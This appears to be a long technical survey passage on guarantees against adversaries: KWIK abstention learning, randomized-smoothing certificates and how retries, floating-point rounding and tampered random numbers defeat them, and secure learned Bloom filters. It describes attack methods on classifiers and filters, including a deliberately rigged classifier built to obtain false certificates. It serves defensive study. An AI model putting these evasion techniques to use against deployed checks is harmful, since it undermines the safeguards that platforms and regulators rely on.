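Some systems must answer each input as it arrives but can learn the correct answer after abstaining, for instance by asking a person. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a guarantee for this case, called KWIK. An adversary chooses the true rule from a known class and then chooses each input. The learner either answers or abstains, and it sees the correct answer, possibly with noise, only when it abstains. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer it gives must be within α of the truth. The number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit, however long the sequence of inputs.

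When the class of rules is finite and the answers have no noise, the learner keeps a list of all rules that fit the answers so far. If all the rules on the list agree on the next input, it gives their answer. Otherwise it abstains, then sees the correct answer and removes at least one rule. It therefore never makes a mistake and abstains at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of rules in the class.

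Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one regular, the instigator, is present without another, the peacemaker. With three regulars, A, B and C, there are six possible rules for who plays which role. In the table, "CA" means that C is the instigator and A the peacemaker, which is the true rule in this example.

| Who is in the bar | Rules still possible | Learner's answer | Outcome |
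|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | AB, AC, BA, BC, CA, CB | No fight | No fight |
| A | AB, AC, BA, BC, CA, CB | Abstains | No fight |
| A, B | BA, BC, CA, CB | Abstains | No fight |
| A, C | BA, CA, CB | Abstains | No fight |
| B | BA, CA | Abstains | No fight |
| B, C | CA | Fight | Fight |

The learner can answer the first input because everyone is present, so the peacemaker must be too. It abstains four times, below the limit of five. With 100 regulars there are 9,900 rules, so the learner abstains at most 9,899 times, even though there are about 10³⁰ possible groups.

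A failure probability is necessary when the answers are noisy. Suppose the learner must estimate the probability that a biased coin comes up heads and sees one toss each time it abstains. By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 abstentions are enough for α = δ = 0.05. With 100 coins, the learner can give each a failure probability of δ/100, which takes 1,659 abstentions per coin. The adversary chooses which coin comes next but cannot influence how it lands, so the tosses of each coin remain independent.

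The guarantee depends on the true rule being in the class. If it is not, the rules on the list can all agree on a wrong answer. The number of abstentions can also be very large. For rules that require certain bits out of n to have particular values, it can grow like 2^(n/2), whereas a learner that is allowed to make mistakes needs to make only n + 1 mistakes. For intervals on the real line, the number of abstentions has no finite limit, although Rejectron can handle intervals because it sees all the test inputs together.

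### Allowing a few mistakes

Allowing a learner a few mistakes can spare it a very large number of abstentions. Suppose exactly one of a million accounts is fraudulent. A learner that may never be wrong has to abstain on each new account until it finds the fraudulent one or only one account is left, which can take 999,999 abstentions. A learner that may make one mistake never has to abstain, because it can answer "honest" for each new account and be wrong only on the fraudulent one.

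*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives a method that works for every finite class, provided the learner sees the correct answer after each input. With a million rules and one mistake allowed, the learner follows the majority of the remaining rules when fewer than 1,000 disagree with it, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. After that mistake, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and the learner avoids further mistakes by abstaining whenever they disagree. In general, a learner allowed M mistakes abstains at most (M + 1)|H|^(1/(M+1)) times, where |H| is the number of rules.

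| Mistakes allowed | Limit on abstentions for a million rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 19 | 0 |

If 19 mistakes are allowed, the learner can follow the majority every time. Which row is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with an abstention. The method is hard to use mainly because keeping track of every remaining rule takes so much computation. Sayedi and colleagues give faster versions for some classes, including linear classifiers whose inputs all lie at least a certain distance from the boundary.

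*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places learners that make a limited number of mistakes and abstentions between ordinary online learning and KWIK. It applies abstention to clean-label attacks, in which the adversary chooses inputs but cannot falsify their labels.

A learner that has to answer every input can still hedge by answering at random. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows how much this can help when the adversary corrupts the training data instead of the test inputs. Suppose the adversary can alter 5% of the training examples, and two possible rules differ only on one input that makes up 10% of the population. The adversary can change the label on half of that input's occurrences, so that the sample looks the same under both rules. A model with a fixed answer is then wrong 10% of the time under one of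 the rules, while a model that tosses a coin on this input is wrong 5% of the time under either.

Blanc proved that the lowest error a randomised model can guarantee against every strategy of such an adversary is 7.5%, or 5% if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed. For models with fixed answers it is 10%. As in robust training, the learner has to go outside the class, because choosing at random among the models in it is not enough. Choosing at random among majority votes of up to seven of them achieves the 7.5%. These figures are averages over the population and the model's random choices, and on the disputed input itself the coin toss still gives the wrong answer half the time.

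## Certifying single predictions by random sampling

Robust error is an average over a population, but a user may want to know whether a small alteration could change the prediction for one particular input. Nobody can test every alteration of an image on a large network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid this problem by building a new classifier g from any existing classifier f. For an image x, g returns the class that f predicts most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every colour value. If f predicts one class much more often than any other, no small alteration of x can change g's answer. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had already proved a weaker version of this guarantee with tools from differential privacy.

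### From a majority to a radius

Suppose f assigns a noisy copy of x to class A with probability p > ½. Changing x by a distance r (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) shifts all its noisy copies by the same distance. g's answer stays the same if f still assigns more than half of the shifted copies to A.

Nothing is known about f except p, so the proof looks for the worst possible f. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, this f assigns A to the points that become relatively less likely after the move. How much a point's likelihood changes depends only on its position along the direction of the move. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, with A on the side that the cloud is leaving. This boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. After the move, the probability of A is

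Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which is above ½ whenever r is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an alteration of length 1 could change one value from minimum to maximum, or 1,000 values by about 3% of the range each. No larger radius can be derived from p alone, because with the f that has the flat boundary, g's answer changes just beyond R. The result guarantees only that g gives the same answer for every input within R of x, and that answer could be wrong for all of them.

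### Estimating the majority

For a neural network, nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, called CERTIFY, estimates it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and choose the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall into that class.
3. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p from this count, with failure probability δ.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

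The bound in step 3 requires the class to be fixed before the counting starts. If the same copies were used to choose the class and to do the counting, and two classes were equally likely, either could get the higher count by chance, and the probability of a false certificate would be 2δ. With separate samples, a bad choice in step 1 usually leads to an abstention.

If all 100,000 copies agree and δ is 0.001, the bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. This is the maximum for that number of copies, even if f gives the same answer to every input and the true radius is therefore infinite. The maximum rises slowly with the number of copies, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. If 1% of the 100,000 copies disagree, the radius is 2.29σ.

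### The ideal classifier and the deployed one

The formula for R is a theorem about g and involves no failure probability. CERTIFY adds the statistical claim that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise it draws, g's answer is constant within the radius it returns. A true certificate covers every alteration within that radius at once, so an adversary gains nothing by trying more of them on g.

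But nobody can run g, because that would require infinitely many noisy copies. A deployed system has to take a new, usually much smaller vote for each input. Cohen and colleagues' second algorithm, PREDICT, takes this vote and returns the leading class only if its lead is statistically significant. Otherwise it abstains. Its answer differs from g's with probability at most δ. With 100 votes split between two classes and δ = 0.001, the leading class needs at least 67. On the ImageNet benchmark, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate, and PREDICT abstained on 12% of images.

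An adversary can make PREDICT abstain far more often without leaving the certified radius. In the example with R = 1.16, an alteration of length 1.1 could reduce the probability of A to 55%. g would still answer A, but PREDICT with 100 votes would abstain about 99% of the time. A system that followed the majority of 100 votes would be wrong about 16% of the time.

### Hundreds of certificates

If a researcher certifies 500 images with δ = 0.001 each, the union bound guarantees only that the probability of at least one false certificate is at most 0.5. Reducing δ to 0.0001 lowers this bound to 0.05 and reduces the maximum radius only from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. With δ at one in a billion, the maximum radius is still 3.53σ.

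Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the right class and a radius of at least r. A few false certificates hardly affect this average. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for them, under which a measured 49% on 500 images implies a true value of at least 48% for those images, at 99.9% confidence. The choice of images adds more uncertainty. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that certified accuracy on 500 random images is within 6.1 points of the population value, at 95% confidence.

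The correction assumes independent noise for each image. Reusing the same noise for all images saves time and keeps each certificate valid, but the certificates can then fail together. The union bound still holds in that case.

### Resubmitting an input until the vote goes wrong

A system that draws new noise for every vote gives a persistent attacker a new chance to succeed each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor". If the system is right about an input with probability q, it is right N times in a row with probability q^N. For q = 0.99 and N = 100, that probability is about 37%.

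In one experiment, a model classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10, and the results were grouped into votes. As more votes were taken on each image, the share of images on which every vote was right fell, even with 100 copies per vote. That share did not fall for a version that used the same noise every time.

Retries are a realistic threat on platforms that block re-uploads of banned images. These platforms often use perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) add smoothing to eight such systems and slightly modify each reference image before publication. Together, these measures reduced the average success rate of attackers with full knowledge of the system from 98.6% to 11.8%. The certificates do not explain this improvement, because the certified radius was about 0.3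 and the tested attacks had lengths of 40 to 180. The defence draws new noise for each comparison, so a user whose altered image is narrowly blocked can upload it again for another chance.

One remedy is a smaller δ. With PREDICT, the probability that any of k attempts returns an answer different from g's is at most kδ. This holds even if each attempt depends on earlier answers, because every attempt draws fresh noise. To keep the total at most 0.05 over a million attempts, δ must be 5 × 10⁻⁸. With 100 votes, the leading class then needs 78 instead of 67, so the system abstains more often. With 10,000 votes, the requirement rises only from about 5,165 to about 5,273. The system must also refuse or review inputs on which it abstains, since an attacker can force abstentions.

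A query budget works without changing the votes, but a δ of 0.001 per attempt adds up to 0.05 after 50 attempts, counted across all of the attacker's accounts.

Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the noise, so that resubmitting an identical input always gives the same answer. However, any mistake is then permanent, and anyone can reproduce it. An attacker can also submit slightly different inputs in search of one that produces a wrong answer under the fixed noise. PREDICT's guarantee does not cover this search, because the attacker chooses new inputs based on earlier answers, which depend on the same noise.

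Under a standard attack with full access to the model, fixed and new noise gave about the same robustness once each vote used around five copies. For a different defence, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model, using a single fixed noise pattern lowered accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%. Cycling through three patterns restored the lost accuracy.

A system could also compute the noise from the input and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same input would produce the same noise. Each altered input would still get new noise and count as a new attempt, so a small δ or a budget remains necessary.

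### Rounding errors

The theorem relies on overlap between the noise clouds around similar inputs. Floating-point arithmetic rounds the result of every addition, so the last digits of a noisy value can reveal which original value it came from. As a result, two clouds that should overlap can be almost completely separate.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, exploit floating-point rounding with a simple classifier. For an input z and the constant a = 210/255, it computes (z − a) + a and returns 1 if the rounded result equals z. In their test, it returned 1 for all noisy copies of a but only 46% of noisy copies of 0. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around a, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is 0.82 away.

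They then built an image classifier with a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though a change of length at most 1 alters its answer on every one. A dishonest company that obtained a regulator's test images could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network and receive excellent certificates.

Their solution is to round noisy images to a fixed grid and draw the rounded values directly, using probabilities calculated with exact arithmetic. This takes almost no extra time if all images share the same noise. For ordinary trained networks, certified accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the standard procedure's, so there is no sign that rounding errors had inflated the standard procedure's results.

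Researchers disagree about whether rounding errors also invalidate certificates for ordinary models. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched just inside the certified radius for inputs that change the model's answer. Against linear classifiers of handwritten digits, where no such input should exist, they succeeded on up to 23% of images. When they also ruled out rounding errors in the measured length of the alteration, the rate fell to at most 0.16%. Against smoothed classifiers, they reported success rates of up to 21% at δ = 0.001.

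Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result for smoothing and raise two objections. The attack appears to count as successful whenever a simple majority vote is wrong, without a confidence interval showing that g itself is wrong. The attack also tries many candidates, so some votes will be wrong by chance. These objections are strong, because a vote of 100 copies can be wrong 16% of the time near the edge of a valid radius, even without rounding errors. A 2024 version of Jin and colleagues' paper still reports the 21% figure. The false certificates for specially built classifiers are not in dispute, and the corrected sampling procedure prevents them.

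### Faulty random numbers and modified models

The noise also has to follow the right distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the default random number generator in the Python library NumPy. By changing one bit in every 64, they could make a model look up to 81 times more or less robust than it was. The randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the change at their default settings.

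One bit can have this much effect because of how software turns random bits into normally distributed noise. A common method uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one bit for the sign and the rest for the position within the slice. A fault in one bit can therefore distort the distribution of the noise. Drawing more samples does not help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong probability.

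The classifier must not change during or after certification either. Voráček and Hein mention a classifier that switches its answer after a million calls, in which case earlier certificates would no longer hold. Developers also change models for ordinary reasons, such as saving memory by storing the weights with less precision.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to update a certificate after the model changes. The method estimates an upper bound ζ on the probability that the old and new models disagree about a noisy copy of the input. The new radius is σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ), where p is the old lower bound on the probability of the predicted class. The estimates of p and ζ can use the same noise, and their failure probabilities add. For 8-bit weights, ζ averaged less than 1% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even so, a ζ of 0.9% would reduce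 a radius of 3.81σ to 2.36σ, so the method certifies the new model directly for very confident predictions.

### How much current models can certify

More noise raises the maximum radius but makes images harder to recognise. Recent systems reduce this problem by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification, a method that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares this method with its own, which chooses the noise level separately for each image.

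The theorem still holds if the noise level is constant within the certified radius. To guarantee this, a second smoothed classifier selects the noise level and certifies that selection. Each certificate gets half of δ, and the smaller of their two radii is the final certified radius. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. The first two result columns use the best of several noise levels for each radius.

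| Radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Noise removal, fixed noise level | Sun, Mao and Vechev, noise level chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 52.4 | 48.0 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 34.8 | 33.6 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 24.0 | 17.0 |

A fixed noise level is slightly better at every radius in the table, but only if the developer knows in advance which radius matters. The 24.0% at radius 2 requires σ = 1.0, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 56.0%. With σ = 0.5, accuracy on unaltered images is 74.4%, but no image can be certified beyond radius 1.6, because the newer results use only 10,000 noisy copies per image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that the underlying classifier is right on 88.6% of images without smoothing.

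Results are much better on simple images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.25 on handwritten digits.

Computing time is another limit. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 100,000 noisy copies of each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

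The certified alterations are still small. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, and changing four of them from minimum to maximum gives an alteration of length 2. Fewer than a quarter of the images in the table have a certificate for alterations of that length.

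## Learned Bloom filters and guarantees that rest on a secret key

Randomized smoothing draws new noise for every vote, whereas a Bloom filter makes its random choices only once, when it is built. The filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970, stores a set of items in compressed form and checks whether a given item belongs to it. It never misses a stored item, but it sometimes returns a false positive, which is a yes for an item outside the set. Databases use Bloom filters to avoid searching a disk for records that do not exist, and web browsers have used them to store lists of malicious addresses.

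The filter consists of m bits, all initially 0, and h hash functions, each of which maps every possible item to a random-looking bit position. Storing an item sets the bits at its h positions to 1. A lookup checks the item's h positions and returns yes only if all of them are 1. If a fraction ρ of the bits are 1, an item that was not stored is a false positive with probability ρ^h. For s stored items, ρ is close to 1 − exp(−hs/m). With ten bits per item and seven hash functions, about half of the bits are 1 and the false positive rate is 0.8%.

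Mitzenmacher (2019) emphasises in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* that the expected false positive rate is the same for every list of distinct items outside the set, provided the list was chosen independently of the hash functions. A tester can therefore measure the rate on any random items outside the set. An adversary who knows the hash functions can compute which items are false positives and query only those. According to *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025), such queries can make lookups up to two times slower in LevelDB and up to eight times slower in RocksDB, two widely used storage systems.

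### Adding a model

In 2018, Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed putting a learned model in front of the filter. The model gives each item a score between 0 and 1, estimating how likely it is to be in the set. If the score reaches a threshold, the learned Bloom filter answers yes immediately. Otherwise it checks a smaller backup filter, which contains every stored item with a score below the threshold, so there are still no false negatives. This saves memory when the stored items share recognisable features, as malicious web addresses often do, because the items the model recognises take up no space in the backup filter.

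Suppose queries about items outside the set come from some distribution. Let a be the probability that such a query scores above the threshold, and b the false positive rate of the backup filter. The overall false positive rate is then

a + (1 − a)b.

When people look up distinct items, a depends entirely on which items they choose, while b hardly does. Like a population error, the false positive rate of a learned filter is therefore defined only for a particular distribution.

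Mitzenmacher proved that a developer can estimate this rate from a test set T if the future queries Q come from the same distribution. Once the filter is built, each query in T is an independent draw that turns out to be a false positive with the same fixed probability, and so is each query in Q. If the two observed rates differ by α or more, at least one of them must be α/2 or more from the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality with α/2 in place of α bounds the probability of each of these events, and the union bound adds them:

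P(rates differ by at least α) ≤ 2 exp(−α²|T|/2) + 2 exp(−α²|Q|/2).

With 100,000 queries in each set and δ = 0.05, α is 0.94 percentage points. Developers often aim for a false positive rate of about 1%, so this tolerance is nearly as large as the target rate, and the multiplicative Chernoff bound would work better. The developer can also use T to choose the threshold. With 100 candidates fixed before anyone looks at T, another union bound raises α only to 1.3 percentage points.

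The negative examples used to train the model can come from a different distribution than the queries. But T must not contain examples that influenced training, and queries must not depend on the filter's earlier answers.

### When the queries change

Mitzenmacher illustrates the dependence on the distribution with a set of 1,000 whole numbers from the range 0 to 999,999. Half are random choices from between 1,000 and 2,000, and the other half are random choices from the rest of the range. A model might learn to give a high score to every number between 1,000 and 2,000 and a low score to all others.

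That range contains 1,001 numbers, of which 500 are in the set, so the model produces 501 false positives. If queries are spread evenly over all 999,000 numbers outside the set, the model's false positive rate is 501/999,000, or about 0.0005. If people ask only about numbers below 100,000, about 99,450 of which are outside the set, the same 501 false positives give a rate of about 0.005, ten times higher. (The paper prints lower figures, which do not follow from its definitions.) If all queries fall between 1,000 and 2,000, the model gives a wrong answer to every query about a number outside the set.

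The filter is the same in all three cases, and no test on the original queries would have revealed the problem. The general bound for a shifted distribution, q + d, is too loose to help, because d is about 0.9 when the queries narrow from a million numbers to 100,000. Mitzenmacher expects such mismatches to be common in security, where people tend to ask about items that resemble the stored ones.

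An attacker can cause such a shift deliberately. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) describes two attacks that Pedro Reviriego and colleagues demonstrated in 2021 on learned filters for malicious web addresses. In the first, the attacker sees only the filter's answers, looks for an item that it accepts, and then makes small changes to that item, since similar items tend to get similar scores. In the second, the attacker knows the model and can choose the changes that affect the score most. Strengthening the backup filter does not prevent either attack, because items with high scores never reach it. Reviriego and colleagues suggested switching to an ordinary Bloom filter after detecting an attack, or adding a second backup filter, but did not prove that either would work.

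### Games that define security

To prove anything about such attackers, we need to specify what they can do. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, define security with a game, later named "always-bet":

1. The attacker chooses the set of items to store.
2. The defender builds the filter with random choices that the attacker cannot see.
3. The attacker submits up to k queries and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers.
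4. The attacker names an item that is neither in the set nor among the queries, and wins if it is a false positive.

A filter with an intended false positive rate of p is secure if no attacker wins with probability noticeably above p. An attacker can win with probability about p by guessing at random, so security means that the queries barely help.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues extend this game to learned filters and add several variants. In their versions, the attacker may see everything listed below except the secret keys.

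| Game | Who chooses the queries | What the attacker sees | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-bet | The attacker | Answers | The attacker names a new item |
| Fully adaptive | The attacker | Answers, model and filter contents | The attacker names a new item |
| Partially adaptive | The attacker chooses a fixed share, and the rest are random | Answers, model and filter contents | The attacker names a new item |
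| Bet-or-pass | The attacker | Answers, model and filter contents | The attacker names a new item or passes |

A filter that is secure in the fully adaptive game is also secure in the partially adaptive one, because an attacker who controls every query could choose some of them at random.

Moni Naor and Noa Oved introduced the bet-or-pass game in 2022 because an average over the defender's random choices can hide a serious failure. The attacker gains 1/p for naming a false positive, loses 1/(1 − p) for a wrong guess and gets zero for passing. A random guess, which is a false positive with probability p, therefore has an expected profit of zero. A filter is secure if no attacker can expect noticeably more.

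Suppose p is 1% and a filter has a 0.5% chance of being built so badly that it accepts every item. Otherwise, its false positive rate is 0.5%. An attacker who must always name an item wins about 1% of the time, so the filter passes the always-bet test. In the bet-or-pass game, the attacker can try ten random items first and bet only if the filter accepts all of them. The attacker then almost never bets on a working filter but earns 100 on a broken one, for an expected profit of about 0.5.

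### Hiding the items behind a key

Naor and Yogev showed how to make any Bloom filter secure in the always-bet game. Before storing or looking up an item, the system scrambles it with a pseudorandom permutation, a one-to-one mapping that depends on a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this mapping from a random one. The AES cipher is the standard practical choice.

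The proof has two steps. First, imagine that the mapping really is random. When the attacker names a new item, its scrambled version is equally likely to be any value that has not yet been used, whatever the attacker has learned. It might as well have been drawn before the filter was built, so it is a false positive with probability at most p. (This ignores a tiny correction that vanishes when the possible items far outnumber the queries.)

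If AES is secure and replaces the random mapping, the attacker's chance of winning exceeds p by at most a negligible amount, for any number of queries that an efficient attacker could make. As with pseudorandom noise in data analysis, an efficient attacker who did noticeably better against AES could be used to distinguish AES from a random mapping, which would contradict its security.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues adapt this to learned filters by using the model only to choose between two filters, A and B, each with its own secret key. Stored items with scores above the threshold go into A, and the others go into B. For each query, the model's score determines which filter to check, and that filter gives the answer, so a high score alone never produces a yes.

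A false positive must therefore be a false positive of A or of B. If their rates are p_A and p_B, an attacker in the fully adaptive game wins with probability at most

max(p_A, p_B),

plus a negligible amount. The accuracy of the model does not appear in this bound. An attacker who slightly alters an accepted web address may keep its score high, but AES turns the altered address into a completely different value, which is no more likely to be a false positive than any other.

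For the bet-or-pass game, they replace A and B with filters based on cuckoo hashing. Each item has one possible cell in each of two tables, and one of those cells holds a short keyed fingerprint of the item. The filter answers yes if either cell contains the item's fingerprint. Naor and Oved had proved that such filters are secure in the bet-or-pass game, and the same division into two cases extends the result to the learned version. The paper leaves open whether the cuckoo version is also secure in the fully adaptive game, although its comparison of the games implies that it is.

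It is less clear whether an ordinary Bloom filter with keyed hash functions is secure in the bet-or-pass game. Tirmazi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, argues that it is not, because the filter may fill up completely and then accept everything. This can happen when a filter has far too few bits. But in a normally designed filter about half of the bits are 0, so the chance that all of them are 1 is negligible. The step in the paper that extends the result to practical filters also gets an inequality backwards.

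### What the model still contributes

A good model reduces errors on ordinary queries. Suppose there are a million stored items and ten million bits for the two keyed filters. The model gives high scores to 80% of the stored items and to only 1% of the other items that people look up. If filter A gets 3.8 million bits and filter B gets the rest, p_A is about 10% and p_B is less than one in a million. Ordinary queries rarely reach filter A, so the overall false positive rate is 0.1%, compared with 0.8% for a single keyed filter of the same total size. But an attacker who submits only items with high scores has about a 10% chance of causing a false positive with each query.

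The developer could lower the attacker's chance by giving every stored item the same number of bits. Both filters would then have a rate of 0.8%, the same as the single filter. The model therefore brings no benefit against a fully adaptive attacker, and it uses memory that could have made the filters larger.

The model can also raise the false positive rate if an attacker poisons its training data. If the poisoned model gives all million stored items high scores, they all go into filter A, whose false positive rate rises from 10% to about 16%. The bound still holds, but p_A is higher than the developer planned. Choosing the filter sizes after training would avoid this.

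Almashaqbeh and colleagues report a more favourable comparison, calculated for 1.7 million web addresses and two megabytes of memory. Their learned filter had fewer false positives than a single keyed filter as long as at most half of the queries were adversarial. The stated parameters do not seem to support this result. The model takes one megabyte, which leaves the keyed filters with about 4.7 bits per item. With half of the queries adversarial and split evenly between the two filters, the standard formula gives an overall rate of at least 5%, compared with about 1% for a single filter that uses all the memory. Their tests on real web addresses without an attacker are more convincing. In those tests, the learned versions nearly always had fewer false positives for the same memory.

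A second backup filter takes extra memory, but the two 128-bit keys add a negligible amount. In Naor and Yogev's measurements, a filter that used AES took 41% to 53% longer per operation than one that used the fastest ordinary hash function.

### An attacker with unlimited computing power

A sufficiently powerful attacker could break the cipher, and could eventually defeat any other filter that saves much memory. A filter with m bits of memory, including its key, has at most 2^m possible states. The attacker queries enough random items and then searches for a state that would have produced all the same answers. By the union bound for finite classes, any such state agrees with the real filter on nearly all other items with high probability, so the attacker can use it to find false positives without further queries.

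Naor and Yogev show that this takes on the order of m/p₀ queries, where p₀ = 2^(−m/s) is roughly the lowest false positive rate that m bits allow for s items. For a million items at ten bits each, that is about 10 billion queries, ignoring constants. The difficult part is searching the 2^m states. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient attacker could do this search, so any filter that saves much memory and resists efficient attackers must rely on cryptography.

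They also built a filter that withstands an attacker with unlimited computing power for a fixed number of queries k. The proof combines a Chernoff bound with a union bound. The filter uses two cuckoo tables in which each fingerprint has about 4 log₂(1/p) bits, and a separate secret function computes each bit. Each function's outputs behave like fair coin tosses for up to 2k/log₂(1/p) inputs, even if an attacker chooses them adaptively, but may become predictable after that. With p = 1% and k = 1,000,000, there are 27 functions, each good for about 300,000 inputs.

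If every query used all 27 functions, they would wear out after 300,000 queries. To make them last longer, imagine that the filter compares fingerprints one bit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. The next comparison starts with the next function in line, so that all the functions get equal use. The proof then has three parts:

- **Total use.** Each bit matches with probability ½, so a comparison takes two bits on average. A query about an item outside the set involves two comparisons, which makes about 4k bits over all k queries. The total can exceed 5k only if fewer than 2k of the first 5k bits are mismatches, when the expected number is 2.5k. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−k/10). For a million queries, each function is then used at most about 185,000 times, well below its limit.
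- **Faulty functions.** Each function has a small probability of not behaving randomly within its limit. A union bound over all the functions keeps the total below p/4.
- **The final guess.** If neither failure occurs, the attacker's final item is a false positive only if all its fingerprint bits match in one of two cells. This has probability at most 2p⁴, which is less than p/2.

Adding p/4 for excessive use brings the total to at most p. The filter needs on the order of s log₂(1/p) + k bits of memory. It needs more secret random bits for each additional query it must withstand, whereas a single AES key is enough for any realistic number of queries from an attacker with ordinary computing power.

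### Leaked keys and changing sets

An attacker who learns the key can scramble items offline and find as many false positives as needed. The proof for the pseudorandom permutation holds even if the attacker sees everything else in the filter's memory, but a key stored next to the filter is likely to leak with it. A browser that stores its own copy of the filter must also store the key, so anyone who installs the browser could extract it. The construction is better suited to a server that keeps the key and returns only answers.

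The proofs for learned filters also assume that the stored set stays fixed. Insertions give an attacker another way to cause errors. In an ordinary Bloom filter with m bits and h known hash functions, the attacker can choose items that each set h new bits, so about m/h insertions fill the filter. For ten million bits and seven hash functions, this takes about 1.4 million insertions, compared with about 23 million if the items are random. A secret key prevents the attacker from choosing items this way, and Naor and Yogev's pseudorandom permutation also works when people add items between queries, but the filter must still be large enough for everything they insert. Tirmazi lists as an open problem whether any learned Bloom filter that allows insertions can have a comparable guarantee.

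### One new guess or many repeated ones

The games measure the attacker's chance of naming one new false positive. This measure suits Naor and Yogev's example of a spam filter that stores approved senders, because the operator can block an address once a spammer has abused it. It also suits a web cache that adds every requested page, since the same page cannot cause a second false positive. In other systems, the attacker can find one false positive, which takes about 100 queries if p = 1%, and then repeat it indefinitely. Almashaqbeh and colleagues' formula for the false positive rate of a mixed workload does not cover such repeats.

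If all k queries are different and about items outside the set, each one could have been the attacker's final guess, so each is a false positive with probability at most about p. The expected number of false positives is then at most about kp, and by Markov's inequality, the chance of ten times that number or more is at most 10%. The always-bet guarantee alone cannot give a much stronger bound, because a filter can satisfy it and still have a 0.5% chance of accepting everything. With 10,000 queries and p = 1%, the expected number of false positives for such a filter is 100, but there is a 0.5% chance that all 10,000 answers are wrong. In 2019, David Clayton and colleagues proposed a game in which the attacker wins by finding more than a set number of distinct false positives. According to Tirmazi, nobody has proved how that game relates to the always-bet and bet-or-pass games.

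Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey (2026), in *How to Train Your Filter*, measured the effect of repeated queries on filters without these keyed defences. They submitted 10 million queries to several kinds of filter, recorded the false positives in the first half and mixed them into the second half, so that repeats made up between 2% and 10% of all queries. The learned filters' false positive rates rose with the share of repeats, because the filters made the same mistakes every time. Repetition can be harmful even without an attacker. When a few items accounted for most of the queries, the learned filters' false positive rates ranged from almost zero to nearly 50%, depending largely on whether the model happened to classify the popular items correctly.

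Adaptive filters solve this problem by correcting each false positive after it happens. The adaptive filter in the experiment stores a short fingerprint of each item. When a false positive occurs, the filter finds the stored item responsible and lengthens its fingerprint so that it no longer matches the queried item. In the tests with repeated false positives, its false positive rate was up to 1,000 times lower than the other filters'.

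The formal guarantee is that every query about an item outside the set has a false positive probability of at most p, regardless of all earlier answers. Martingale bounds need this condition, and with it they can limit the total number of false positives even if an adversary chooses and repeats the queries. With a million queries and p = 1%, Freedman's inequality limits false positives to about 10,530, except with probability one in a million.

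The filter needs feedback about its mistakes. This is easy to get in front of a database, where a failed search reveals the error, but not in a spam filter that nobody checks. Lengthening the fingerprints also requires access to the complete original set, which adds little overhead when a database already stores it. A learned filter cannot correct its model's errors this way, because lengthening a fingerprint in the backup filter does not change the model's score. Sabale and colleagues suggest combining learned and adaptive filters but have not built such a system.

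## Language models under many repeated attempts

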